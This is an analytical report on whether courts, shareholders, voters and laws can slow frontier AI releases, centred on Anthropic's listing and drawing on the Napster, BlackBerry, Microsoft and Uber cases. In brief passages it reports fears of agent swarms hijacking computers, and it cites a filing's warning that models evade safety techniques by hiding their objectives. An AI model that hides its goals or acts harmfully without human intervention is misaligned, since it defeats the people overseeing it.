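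### What "pacing the frontier" means

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

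Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks current models are far better to study, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
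2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying them.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it.

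Outside evaluators make it possible to verify a company's promise to slow down, but they don't slow the company by themselves. Amodei describes them as checking, reporting and helping to assess models, and he does not mention a power to block a release. A damning report could still delay a model by embarrassing Anthropic or alerting a regulator.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November, and that the White House had advocated similar steps for the whole industry in its Accord on Super Intelligence. He outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe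 that nobody could build AI safely.

Anthropic's releases did not visibly slow. It launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after the first essay and one day before the roadshow for its listing. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, the model set a record on an index that combines many AI benchmarks, scoring above the earlier trend. Amodei had never promised to slow down alone, so the release did not break his word, but his proposal also can't affect the pace of deployment until competitors or governments act on it.

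### The pause Anthropic stopped promising

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 included a pledge not to train more capable models unless adequate safety measures were already in place, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026.

Under the new policy, Anthropic would pause only if it were at the front of the field and the risk of catastrophe were material. The company also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

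The condition about leadership matters a great deal when competitors are close. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 on the same index, according to Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Anthropic could have argued that it had no duty to pause, even if its model was dangerous, because it was not clearly ahead. OpenAI could have said the same if it had such a policy. If every leading company waits to pause until it is clearly ahead, it might be that none ever does.

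Anthropic's leaders apparently thought falling behind was the greater danger, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. If a careful company stops and a careless one doesn't, the public still faces the dangerous model, and the careful company loses its influence over other companies.

A critic quoted by Atlas Daily replied that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. This is a good reply because a law would also bind careless companies. Amodei accepted much of it in the legislation he outlined in November, nine months after Anthropic dropped its own pledge.

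As *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues, Anthropic made a real sacrifice for one of its safety positions in the spring, when it refused the Pentagon's terms. Tech Trenches points out that the company was worth about $4 billion when it made the pledge, but is too harsh in suggesting that it kept its promises only while they required little sacrifice. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* focuses instead on who will have the authority to slow or stop the next model once Anthropic is a public company.

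Anthropic submitted its draft listing papers about three months after it dropped the pledge. There is no direct evidence that the plan to list influenced the decision, and competition is enough to explain it. Still, the pledge would have been awkward in a prospectus. Shareholders could have sued if Anthropic told them it would pause and then didn't, and an actual pause would have lost them money.

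### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's registration statement of 26 October contains more than 90 pages of risk factors, but length alone is weak evidence of candour. Companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before going public, as Jay Ritter, an expert on listings at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Some of the warnings are much less common. Anthropic warned that its models could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", Nolan reports. It also said that the models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so it may become less able to measure whether they are safe. On litigation, it warned that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to postpone purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

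Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading that Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The company told investors that it would accept embedded evaluators, but that the rest of "Pacing the Frontier" had to apply across the industry. In his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

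Six weeks earlier, Amodei had written that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". That is compatible with the plan Anthropic described to its investors, since a company can want a legal limit on how fast all companies develop AI and still move fast until one exists. But anyone who bought the shares was investing in fast development, and the law Anthropic's own chief executive is asking for would interfere with the plan.

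The filing also sets out who controls the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale. Anthropic divides the votes among them as follows.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it |
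| F | A company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes only on certain limited matters |

The trust is supposed to consist of people with no financial stake in Anthropic, so it is the natural body to defend an expensive delay. But Mowshowitz says the founders and employees can together overrule it, and he regards it as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Critics had made a similar complaint before the listing. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the trust and the board as weak and finds no clear account of how Anthropic would decide to stop building larger models.

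As long as the founders stay, they mostly decide whether to hold back a model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Nobody outside the company can test that yet, because Anthropic grew quickly until the third quarter of 2026 and listed only weeks later.

### The statement on the day of pricing

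On 18 November, the day Anthropic set its share price, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories said Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also criticised Anthropic for dropping the pause pledge in February. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster progress, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* (2026).

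The statement had no visible effect on the sale. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the range it had proposed. EconoTimes reports that the banks then bought all 147 million extra shares available to them, which brought the offering to about $93.5 billion.

This was a weak test of the statement, because large investors had spent the previous week deciding how many shares they wanted. They had also been more cautious than the final price suggests, since it valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, well below the $2 trillion first expected, according to Faisal. The wider fall in technology shares and the company's slower growth are more likely reasons for the lower valuation than its safety record.

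The statement could do more damage to recruitment. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's employees joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for, and that other companies copied such practices to compete for staff. If he is right, an attack on Anthropic's reputation by well-known scientists threatens its ability to hire staff, whom it needs as much as money. Any effect on its releases would take months or years to appear.

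### Ballots, a bill and boycotts

Voters had more direct power over data centres than the signatories had over Anthropic. On 3 November, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about restricting data centre construction, and the centres' opponents won nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

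These voters were mostly trying to protect their towns, not to slow AI, but a shortage of data centres would affect AI companies' releases regardless. Existing computers can keep running, and developers can often build in another town or state, but the measures are likely to raise costs and delay some projects. They could affect models released in 2028 more than those released in 2027. Developers would find it much harder to avoid many similar votes or statewide restrictions.

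The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology shares, fell 5.5% on 5 November. Investors worried that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). They were also worried about financing and the returns on AI spending, so the vote explains only part of the fall.

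Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the bill is broad enough to cover existing products. If so, AI companies could have to withdraw models already on sale, which would go further than any of the lawsuits against them.

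If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the new Congress. This ban has a better chance of passing, partly because Amodei has asked for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Casar and Amodei may disagree about where the limit should be, but Anthropic would find it difficult to oppose the idea in public.

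Consumers have also tried to reward or punish AI companies. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands, Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts, Atlas Daily reports. This increased the use of Anthropic's model without doing much harm to OpenAI's. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Faisal, up from 800 million in October 2025.

A boycott of a single chatbot mostly moves people to another one. The most effective user protest so far sought to restore a model rather than slow deployment. In August 2025, ChatGPT's customers persuaded OpenAI within days to bring back GPT-4o.

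### Whether shareholders will want speed or caution

Anthropic's new shareholders cannot outvote the founders, but they can sell their shares. If enough of them sell, the share price falls, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and reduces the value of employees' stock. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicts that pressure for profits will test the company's commitment to benefiting humanity, and notes that the filing leaves the company some discretion.

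Anthropic's computing commitments add to this pressure. They total roughly $800 billion, or almost 12 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic can meet them only if it keeps growing quickly, and it relies on new models to bring in new customers.

By a rough calculation, releasing a model a month late might cost Anthropic nearly $3 billion in quarterly revenue, about twice its settlement with authors. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, and at the same rate would reach about $24.4 billion in the next quarter. The estimate assumes that the late model would delay all of that growth by a month. The true cost would probably be smaller, because customers would keep buying the older models, but the board of a listed company would notice either loss.

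Others expect a listing to make AI companies more careful, since shareholders also lose money when a model causes harm. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, a serious failure could hurt investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments or a loss of customers' trust. Investors therefore have good reason to want Anthropic to prevent accidents, but because slower deployments also hurt them, they would like it to do so without delaying releases.

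Disclosure duties are also limited because they require companies to warn investors about events that could reduce the value of their shares, and assume that the worst outcome is financial. The State of AI therefore expected companies to describe catastrophic risk in terms of regulation, reputation and liability. Anthropic did mention existential risk explicitly. However, Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote little about the risks to people other than investors, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. This would give outsiders better information, but it would slow a release only if someone had the power to act on what they read.

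Anthropic's listing made it easier for shareholders to sue over the company's public purpose. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh that purpose as well as profit, and only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares, which would be worth $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. In a listed company, they need only $2 million worth, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offering price.

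A wealthy critic could now buy Anthropic shares and argue in court that the company was releasing models recklessly, and another shareholder could argue that it was being too cautious. Both would probably lose, because Delaware law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a reasonable person could defend. They might still obtain internal documents about how the board decided whether to release a model.

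A falling share price is more likely than any of these duties to slow a company down, because it limits how much computing power the company can buy. But it can also make executives hurry. After disappointing results, a company may release a model early to win back investors, and Anthropic has to keep up with other listed companies, including Google's owner, Alphabet. Anthropic has been public for less than three weeks, which is too short to show whether being listed slows its releases or speeds them up, but research on earlier listings offers some evidence about how going public affects innovation.

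OpenAI is more exposed to investors' doubts than Anthropic because it spends more than it earns. Its operating loss was about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, according to Faisal, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* that backers are concerned about the company's valuation. The Information estimated that OpenAI would burn $45 billion in cash in 2026. At that rate, the $10 billion it cut from its funding target would have paid for less than three months.

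That is not enough to stop OpenAI from releasing models, and it expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. But if that growth doesn't happen and investors stay reluctant, OpenAI will have to buy less computing power or accept a lower price for its shares. Two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless market sentiment toward AI improves.

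## Napster, BlackBerry and Microsoft

No American court is known to have ordered an AI company to take a frontier model off the market, but judges have issued similar orders against earlier technology companies. A series of orders in 2000 and 2001 ended Napster's free music service. BlackBerry's maker paid $612.5 million to avoid an injunction, and its customers never lost their email. Microsoft went on selling Windows after a judge ordered the company to split in two.

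### The orders against Napster

Napster, which appeared in June 1999, was a free program for copying music from other people's computers. A user put songs in a folder, and the program sent the file names, but not the songs, to Napster's servers. When someone else searched for a song, the servers looked for matching names among the users who were online and sent back the internet address of one who had it. The song then went directly from one computer to the other.

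Record companies sued Napster in December 1999. On 26 July 2000, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal court in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction that barred Napster from helping users exchange the companies' songs. The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction two days later, hours before Napster would have had to close (CNNfn, *Napster wins reprieve*, 2000). The stay lasted more than six months (ABC News, *Court Rules Against Napster*), and Napster used the time to grow.

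On 12 February 2001, the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.*, agreeing with Patel that most users were infringing copyright. As many as 87% of the files on Napster may have been copyrighted. Napster compared itself to the makers of video recorders, whom the Supreme Court had protected in 1984 because their machines had substantial lawful uses. The Ninth Circuit accepted that Napster might have such uses too, and faulted Patel for considering only how people used it at the time. But Napster ran the index itself, and it could have blocked the more than 12,000 infringing files that the record industry had told it about.

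The judges still thought Patel's order was too broad, because it left Napster to find every infringing song by itself. Under her revised order of March 2001, the record companies had to supply the artist, the title and at least one file name for each song. Napster then had to keep searching its index and block every file that contained the song.

Napster's first filter relied on file names, so users could get around it by misspelling them. On 2 July, Napster switched off file transfers to install a filter that recognised songs by their sound, according to Pollstar's *Napster Can Go Back Online*. Napster told Patel on 11 July that it could now block more than 99% of infringing files, but she wanted 100%, according to Fox News' *Napster Can Go Back Online, Appeals Court Rules*. She ordered Napster to keep transfers off until it had made every effort to "get it down to zero".

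The appeals court suspended this order after a week, but Napster never restarted the free service. It hoped to return as a paid service but could not get licences from the major record companies. In March 2002, the Ninth Circuit upheld the shutdown order in its second *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc* (2002), though by then the ruling made little practical difference.

### Why Napster could not survive them

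The filtering order hurt Napster more than the brief order to stay offline, because copying copyrighted songs was the main reason to use it. Between February and June 2001, while Napster was still online and trying to obey the judge, the monthly time home users in 14 countries spent on it fell by 65%, according to ClickZ's *Napster Users Fan Out in Search of File-Swapping Apps*. The number of users fell by 31%, from 26.4 million to 18.3 million, and the average user's time halved, from about four hours a month to two.

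The order was easy to enforce because every search went through the central index on Napster's servers, so Patel could control the whole network by giving orders to one company. She appointed a technical adviser to help her judge whether the filter worked.

Napster also had too little money to wait for a better outcome or pay for one. It did not charge its users. In February 2001 it offered the record companies $1 billion over five years, which it planned to raise from future subscriptions, but they turned it down. When it filed for bankruptcy in June 2002, it listed assets of about $7.9 million and liabilities of about $101 million, according to CBS News' *Swan Song*. The media company Bertelsmann had lent it $91 million and agreed to buy what was left, but a bankruptcy judge blocked the sale because of a conflict of interest. The software company Roxio bought the Napster name that November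 for about $5 million.

File sharing continued without Napster. People downloaded more than 3 billion files through four competing systems in August 2001, compared with 2.8 billion through Napster in February, according to the research company Webnoize, cited in Adweek. Some of these systems had no central index, so no single company could switch them off. The record companies sued several of the systems' makers. The best known, LimeWire, kept operating until a judge issued a permanent injunction in 2010, four years after they sued it.

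If the record companies wanted to punish Napster, they succeeded. If they wanted less copying, the order achieved very little in its first months.

### BlackBerry and the price of a threat

In November 2001, NTP, a Virginia company that owned patents on wireless email but made no products, sued Research In Motion (RIM), the Canadian maker of the BlackBerry. A year later, a jury awarded NTP $23 million, according to Pinsent Masons' *RIM did infringe patents says court*. Judge James Spencer raised the total to $53.7 million in August 2003 because RIM had infringed the patents wilfully.

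Spencer also barred RIM from selling BlackBerrys in the United States until the patents expired in May 2012, according to InternetNews' *Patent Suit Against RIM Moves On*. But he suspended the injunction during RIM's appeal because, as the Federalist Society quotes him, "the stay is in the public interest". Many people already relied on the device. RIM therefore kept selling BlackBerrys after losing the trial, and a large AI company probably would too.

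RIM's appeal gave it two more years. Judge Linn of the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, wrote that Spencer had misread a term in the patents. In August 2005, the court reversed or vacated nine of the 16 findings of infringement and cancelled the damages and the injunction, but it left enough of the verdict in place that Spencer could issue a new injunction.

The patent office was re-examining NTP's patents, and RIM asked Spencer to wait for the result. He refused on 30 November 2005, in *NTP, Inc. v. Research in Motion, Ltd* (2005), and moved on to the injunction and damages. That day he also refused to enforce a $450 million settlement that the companies had announced in March but failed to complete. In January 2006, the Supreme Court declined to hear RIM's case, so whether BlackBerry's American customers faced a shutdown now depended only on Spencer's decision.

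One of those customers was the US government. The Justice Department told Spencer that federal employees depended on their BlackBerrys and that an injunction might cut them off. Under federal law, a patent owner can claim compensation when the government uses its invention but cannot stop it from doing so. NTP was willing to exempt government users, but the department doubted that RIM could reliably separate them from other users. Anthropic had a similar problem in June 2026, when it could not tell foreign users from Americans and cut off both groups.

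By the time Spencer held a hearing on 24 February 2006, the patent office had found every patent in the case invalid, according to Pizzi (2006). NTP could still appeal, which might take years, and Spencer did not have to wait for the outcome. He issued no order at the hearing and urged the companies to settle. RIM had announced replacement software that it thought would avoid the patents, but customers would have had to install it. On 3 March, RIM paid NTP $612.5 million for a licence.

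RIM's settlement was more than 11 times the 2003 award, for patents that the government had just rejected. RIM paid most of the difference to be certain of the outcome. Its revenue was about $2.07 billion in the financial year that had just ended, so the settlement equalled roughly 108 days of revenue. Anthropic's settlement with authors equalled 99 days of its revenue at the time. Both companies paid heavily to avoid a small chance of disaster, and both kept selling their products.

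The threat did slow BlackBerry's growth a little. RIM said the uncertainty had reduced its number of new subscribers that winter, since businesses hesitated to buy a device that might stop working. The developer of an AI model could lose customers over a similar threat even if the judge never issued the order.

NTP and the record companies also wanted different things. NTP sold no email service, so an injunction was useful to it only as leverage for a settlement. The record companies sold music and saw Napster as a threat to their business, so they could reasonably prefer closing it to taking its money. Authors who want to be paid for their books are closer to NTP's position. A competitor such as Musk, or a family that thinks a chatbot is dangerous, may be less interested in a payment.

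A plaintiff like NTP would be in a weaker position today. Ten weeks after RIM settled, the Supreme Court decided *eBay*, which made it much harder for a patent owner who only wants licence fees to get an injunction.

### Microsoft and the browser

The US government's dispute with Microsoft was about Internet Explorer, the web browser Microsoft supplied with Windows. The government believed that Microsoft was using its control of Windows to destroy a competing browser made by Netscape. A settlement that a court had approved in 1995 barred Microsoft from making computer manufacturers take another product to get Windows. It still allowed Microsoft to develop "integrated products", and the two sides disagreed about whether Windows with a browser was one.

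In December 1997, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to stop requiring manufacturers to take Internet Explorer with Windows 95. Microsoft then offered them a choice between an outdated version of Windows and one that did not work. It backed down in January and let manufacturers hide the browser's icon. A judge can order a company to redesign its software, but the company's engineers know it far better than the judge does and can make compliance look impossible.

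Windows 98, due that summer, had the browser built in more deeply. On 12 May 1998, the D.C. Circuit ruled that Jackson's order did not apply to Windows 98. In June the court threw out the order altogether, partly because it thought judges should be wary of second-guessing software design. Microsoft released Windows 98 two days later.

The Justice Department and 20 states had already filed a broader suit accusing Microsoft of illegally protecting its monopoly. They won at trial, and in June 2000 Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into one company for Windows and another for its other software. He suspended the order the same month so that Microsoft could appeal. The orders did little to interrupt Windows releases during these years.

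| Date | The case | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 1997 | Jackson bars Microsoft from requiring the browser with Windows 95 | |
| 12 May 1998 | The appeals court exempts Windows 98 | |
| 25 June 1998 | | Windows 98 |
| 17 February 2000 | | Windows 2000 |
| 7 June 2000 | Jackson orders the break-up | |
| 20 June 2000 | Jackson suspends the break-up during the appeal | |
| 14 September 2000 | | Windows Me |
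| 28 June 2001 | The appeals court cancels the break-up | |
| 25 October 2001 | | Windows XP |
| 2 November 2001 | Microsoft and the Justice Department announce a settlement | |

The D.C. Circuit agreed unanimously in 2001 that Microsoft had broken the law to protect its Windows monopoly. But it rejected some of Jackson's other findings, and it cancelled the break-up because he had not held a hearing on the remedy. It also removed him from the case for giving secret interviews to reporters. The government then stopped seeking a break-up.

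The settlement became a consent decree, which a court can enforce as its own order. A new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, approved most of it in November 2002. Microsoft had to let manufacturers install competing programs and hide Microsoft's, and could not punish them for doing so. It also had to give other software companies the technical information they needed to work with Windows, but it could keep the browser's code in Windows. A committee of three experts monitored compliance. The decree was meant to last five years, but extensions kept it in force until May 2011, partly because Microsoft was slow to produce the technical information.

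### Whether the case made room for Google

Some lawyers and economists believe that the case prevented Microsoft from crushing Google, which started in 1998. Most of Google's early users reached it through Internet Explorer on Windows. Microsoft could have steered them to its own search engine or made Google's site work badly, but it would have had good reason to fear another lawsuit. The decree also helped Google directly at least once. In 2007, after Google complained that Windows Vista favoured Microsoft's own program for searching a computer's files, Microsoft agreed to let users and manufacturers choose a different default.

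Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, has also blamed the case for the company's failure in mobile phones. He said in 2019 that without that distraction, most people would be using Microsoft's phone software instead of Google's Android. He had an interest in blaming the case rather than the quality of Microsoft's product.

Sceptics point out that the case did not save Netscape. Internet Explorer had more than 90% of the browser market by the time the decree took effect. They also argue that Google won because its results were better and because Microsoft was slow to see how much money search advertising could make. In 2006, Google objected that a new version of Internet Explorer sent searches to Microsoft by default. The Justice Department declined to act because users could easily change the setting, but Google kept growing. When Microsoft later promoted its search engine Bing through Windows,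 few people switched.

The case seems to have made Microsoft more careful about how it treated competitors, though the sceptics are probably right that Google would have succeeded without it. There is much less evidence that the case slowed Microsoft's own products. Vista was years late, mainly because its design was too ambitious and Microsoft moved engineers off it to fix security flaws in Windows XP.

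Competition law is also poorly suited to slowing a technology, because in the Microsoft case the government wanted customers to have more browsers to choose from. If the case did help Google, it led to more new software from a company that later became one of the largest AI developers.

### The Google search case

Google later faced a similar case. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, mainly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. In September 2025, he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop the payments, but he prohibited exclusive contracts for its search engine and its Gemini AI app. He also ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors.

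AI was an important reason for this restraint. Mehta wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case, because AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades. He was reluctant to intervene heavily in a market that might soon change by itself. The remedy may even speed up AI deployment, because AI developers can qualify for Google's data and phone makers can offer a competing chatbot alongside Gemini.

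Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that the remedies do not match the seriousness of what Google did. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government. The article followed another defeat for the government in a separate case, in which Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to make Google sell its advertising technology businesses. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that federal agencies have failed in all three of their attempts to break up major technology companies.

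Both sides have appealed Mehta's rulings. The government wants the D.C. Circuit to reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argue that without a ban on such payments, Google can use its illegal gains to buy future defaults (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google says it won by "competition on the merits" and wants the whole verdict reversed (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026).

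The Justice Department and Google asked for oral arguments as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. That would be more than six years after the government sued. They are still arguing in the trial court about what the remedies require, and Google accuses the government of demanding more than Mehta ordered (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

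### How closely an AI company resembles Napster

Like Napster, OpenAI and Anthropic control their services centrally. Their best models run on servers they own or rent, so a judge could stop a model everywhere by ordering one company to shut it down. Anthropic showed how quickly a company can do this when it disabled Fable 5 within hours. An order would be much less effective against a developer that had published its model's weights, because anyone with a copy and powerful enough computers could keep running the model.

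Users of a banned chatbot would look for another one, as Napster's users did, but they might find it harder to switch. File-sharing programs ran on their users' own computers and internet connections, so a new network could grow almost for free, whereas a chatbot company needs expensive computing power for every additional user. If a court closed ChatGPT, competitors might not have the capacity to serve its 1.2 billion weekly users for some time. An order against the largest developer could therefore reduce total AI use more than the Napster order reduced file sharing, at least at first.

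AI companies have also used copyrighted work without permission, but chatbots seldom reproduce whole books, whereas Napster's users received whole songs. That difference helped Anthropic and Meta win their rulings on training. However, while Napster could block a song by removing its name from an index, an AI developer cannot easily remove a book from a trained model. It can filter the model's answers, but no filter is perfect, so it could not guarantee zero copying if a judge insisted on it, as Patel did with Napster.

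A strict filter would still do an AI company much less harm than it did Napster. Most of what people do with Claude or ChatGPT, such as programming or drafting letters, does not depend on reproducing someone else's text. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year while the company was bound by its promise to filter song lyrics. Napster had some lawful uses, such as promoting musicians who wanted to give their songs away, but these attracted too few people to keep the service alive.

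The difference in money is even larger. Anthropic raised about $93.5 billion in its listing, so it could afford to appeal for years, as RIM did, or to pay far more than RIM paid. Small AI companies are financially much closer to Napster. One of them, Ross Intelligence, closed before any court had ruled against it.

A large company's revenue also makes an early injunction expensive for the plaintiff. In federal court, a private plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction normally has to post a bond, which compensates the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. The federal government does not have to post one. Patel set the bond at $5 million in the Napster case. Anthropic took in that much about every 40 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A judge can choose a low figure, but a bond that covered even a month of Anthropic's lost sales could reach billions of dollars, which few authors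 or families could raise.

The legal test is also stricter than it was in Napster's time, because *Winter* ended the Ninth Circuit's more lenient standard for irreparable harm.

Unlike Napster, the leading AI companies have the government as a customer. That helped RIM, the maker of the BlackBerry, but it may protect the AI companies' public products less. The Justice Department worried about a BlackBerry shutdown because it doubted that RIM could keep federal users connected while cutting off everyone else. Anthropic built a separate version of Claude for national security work, so a judge could let agencies keep a version like that while ordering the company to withdraw the one it sells to everyone else.

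## Uber and Meta

Uber and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, both went public while facing lawsuits and kept growing. In August 2020, California won an order that could have forced Uber to rebuild its business in the state, but voters changed the law 12 weeks later. Meta lost its first trials over harm to young users in March 2026, almost 14 years after its listing. It has since agreed to restrict how teenagers use its apps but has not had to withdraw any of them.

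### Launch first, change the law later

Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in 2010 as UberCab. Within months, city and state regulators told it to stop running an unlicensed taxi service. The company dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. In 2013, California created a new legal category for businesses that connect passengers with drivers through an app, which allowed Uber to operate legally.

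*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) describes companies whose business plans depend largely on changing the law. These regulatory entrepreneurs start in a legal grey area, try to grow "too big to ban", and ask their users to lobby for them if regulators object. The strategy suits companies with a lot of money and a product that can spread quickly.

Uber lost some fights over city rules. In May 2016, voters in Austin, Texas, refused to repeal a rule requiring fingerprint checks for drivers, and Uber and its competitor Lyft left the city two days later. They returned a year later, after the state legislature overrode Austin's rules. In New York, Uber defeated a proposed limit on the number of its cars in 2015, but the city adopted one in 2018.

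Scholars disagree about whether this is a healthy way to change laws. *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, by Collier, Dubal and Carter, found that Uber largely prevailed over its opponents in American cities and states, and that drivers gained less than customers. Pollman and Barry warn of harm where a company's interests diverge from the public's. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) gives a more hopeful account, describing opportunities for democratic feedback. That feedback is lopsided, though, if only the company can message every user.

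AI developers have followed part of this strategy. They copied books and articles before any court had ruled on whether this was legal, and hundreds of millions of people were using the resulting models by the time judges took up the question. But while Uber needed new laws in many places, AI developers will not need to change copyright law if courts accept their argument that it already permits training.

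### Waymo's suit and the crash in Tempe

Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, sued Uber in February 2017. It alleged that an engineer, Anthony Levandowski, had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files before leaving to found a start-up that Uber then bought. In May, Judge Alsup ordered Uber to return the files and keep Levandowski away from its work on laser sensors, but allowed it to keep developing and testing its cars.

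Waymo and Uber settled in February 2018, on the fifth day of the trial. Uber gave Waymo 0.34% of its shares, worth about $245 million, and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information. The settlement removed a serious legal risk 15 months before Uber's listing.

The next month, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber immediately suspended its tests in every city and did not put self-driving cars back on public roads until December. The crash stopped the tests for nine months, which the lawsuit had never done. OpenAI likewise slowed its training after the Hugging Face attack, three months before California sued.

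### California's order against Uber and Lyft

Uber treats its drivers as independent contractors, so it does not owe them the minimum wage, overtime pay and other benefits that employees get. In April 2019, it warned investors in its registration papers that its business would suffer if it had to treat drivers as employees. It still raised $8.1 billion in May by selling shares at $45 each, though the price fell 7.6% on the first day of trading.

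That September, California passed Assembly Bill 5. The law treats a worker as an employee unless the company proves that it does not control how the worker does the job, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the worker has an independent trade. Uber had particular trouble with the second condition, since it had to argue that driving passengers was not its usual business.

| Date | Event |
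|---|---|
| 1 January 2020 | Assembly Bill 5 takes effect |
| 5 May 2020 | California and three cities sue Uber and Lyft |
| 10 August 2020 | Judge Ethan Schulman grants a preliminary injunction |
| 20 August 2020 | The appeals court suspends it |
| 22 October 2020 | The appeals court upholds it |
| 3 November 2020 | Voters pass Proposition 22 |
| 10 February 2021 | California's Supreme Court declines to review the injunction |

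California's attorney general and the city attorneys of Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego brought the case, according to FordHarrison's *California Appellate Court Affirms Preliminary Injunction* (2020). Justia's *People v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* reports their argument that misclassifying drivers denied them benefits, gave the companies an unfair advantage over competitors and cost the public tax revenue.

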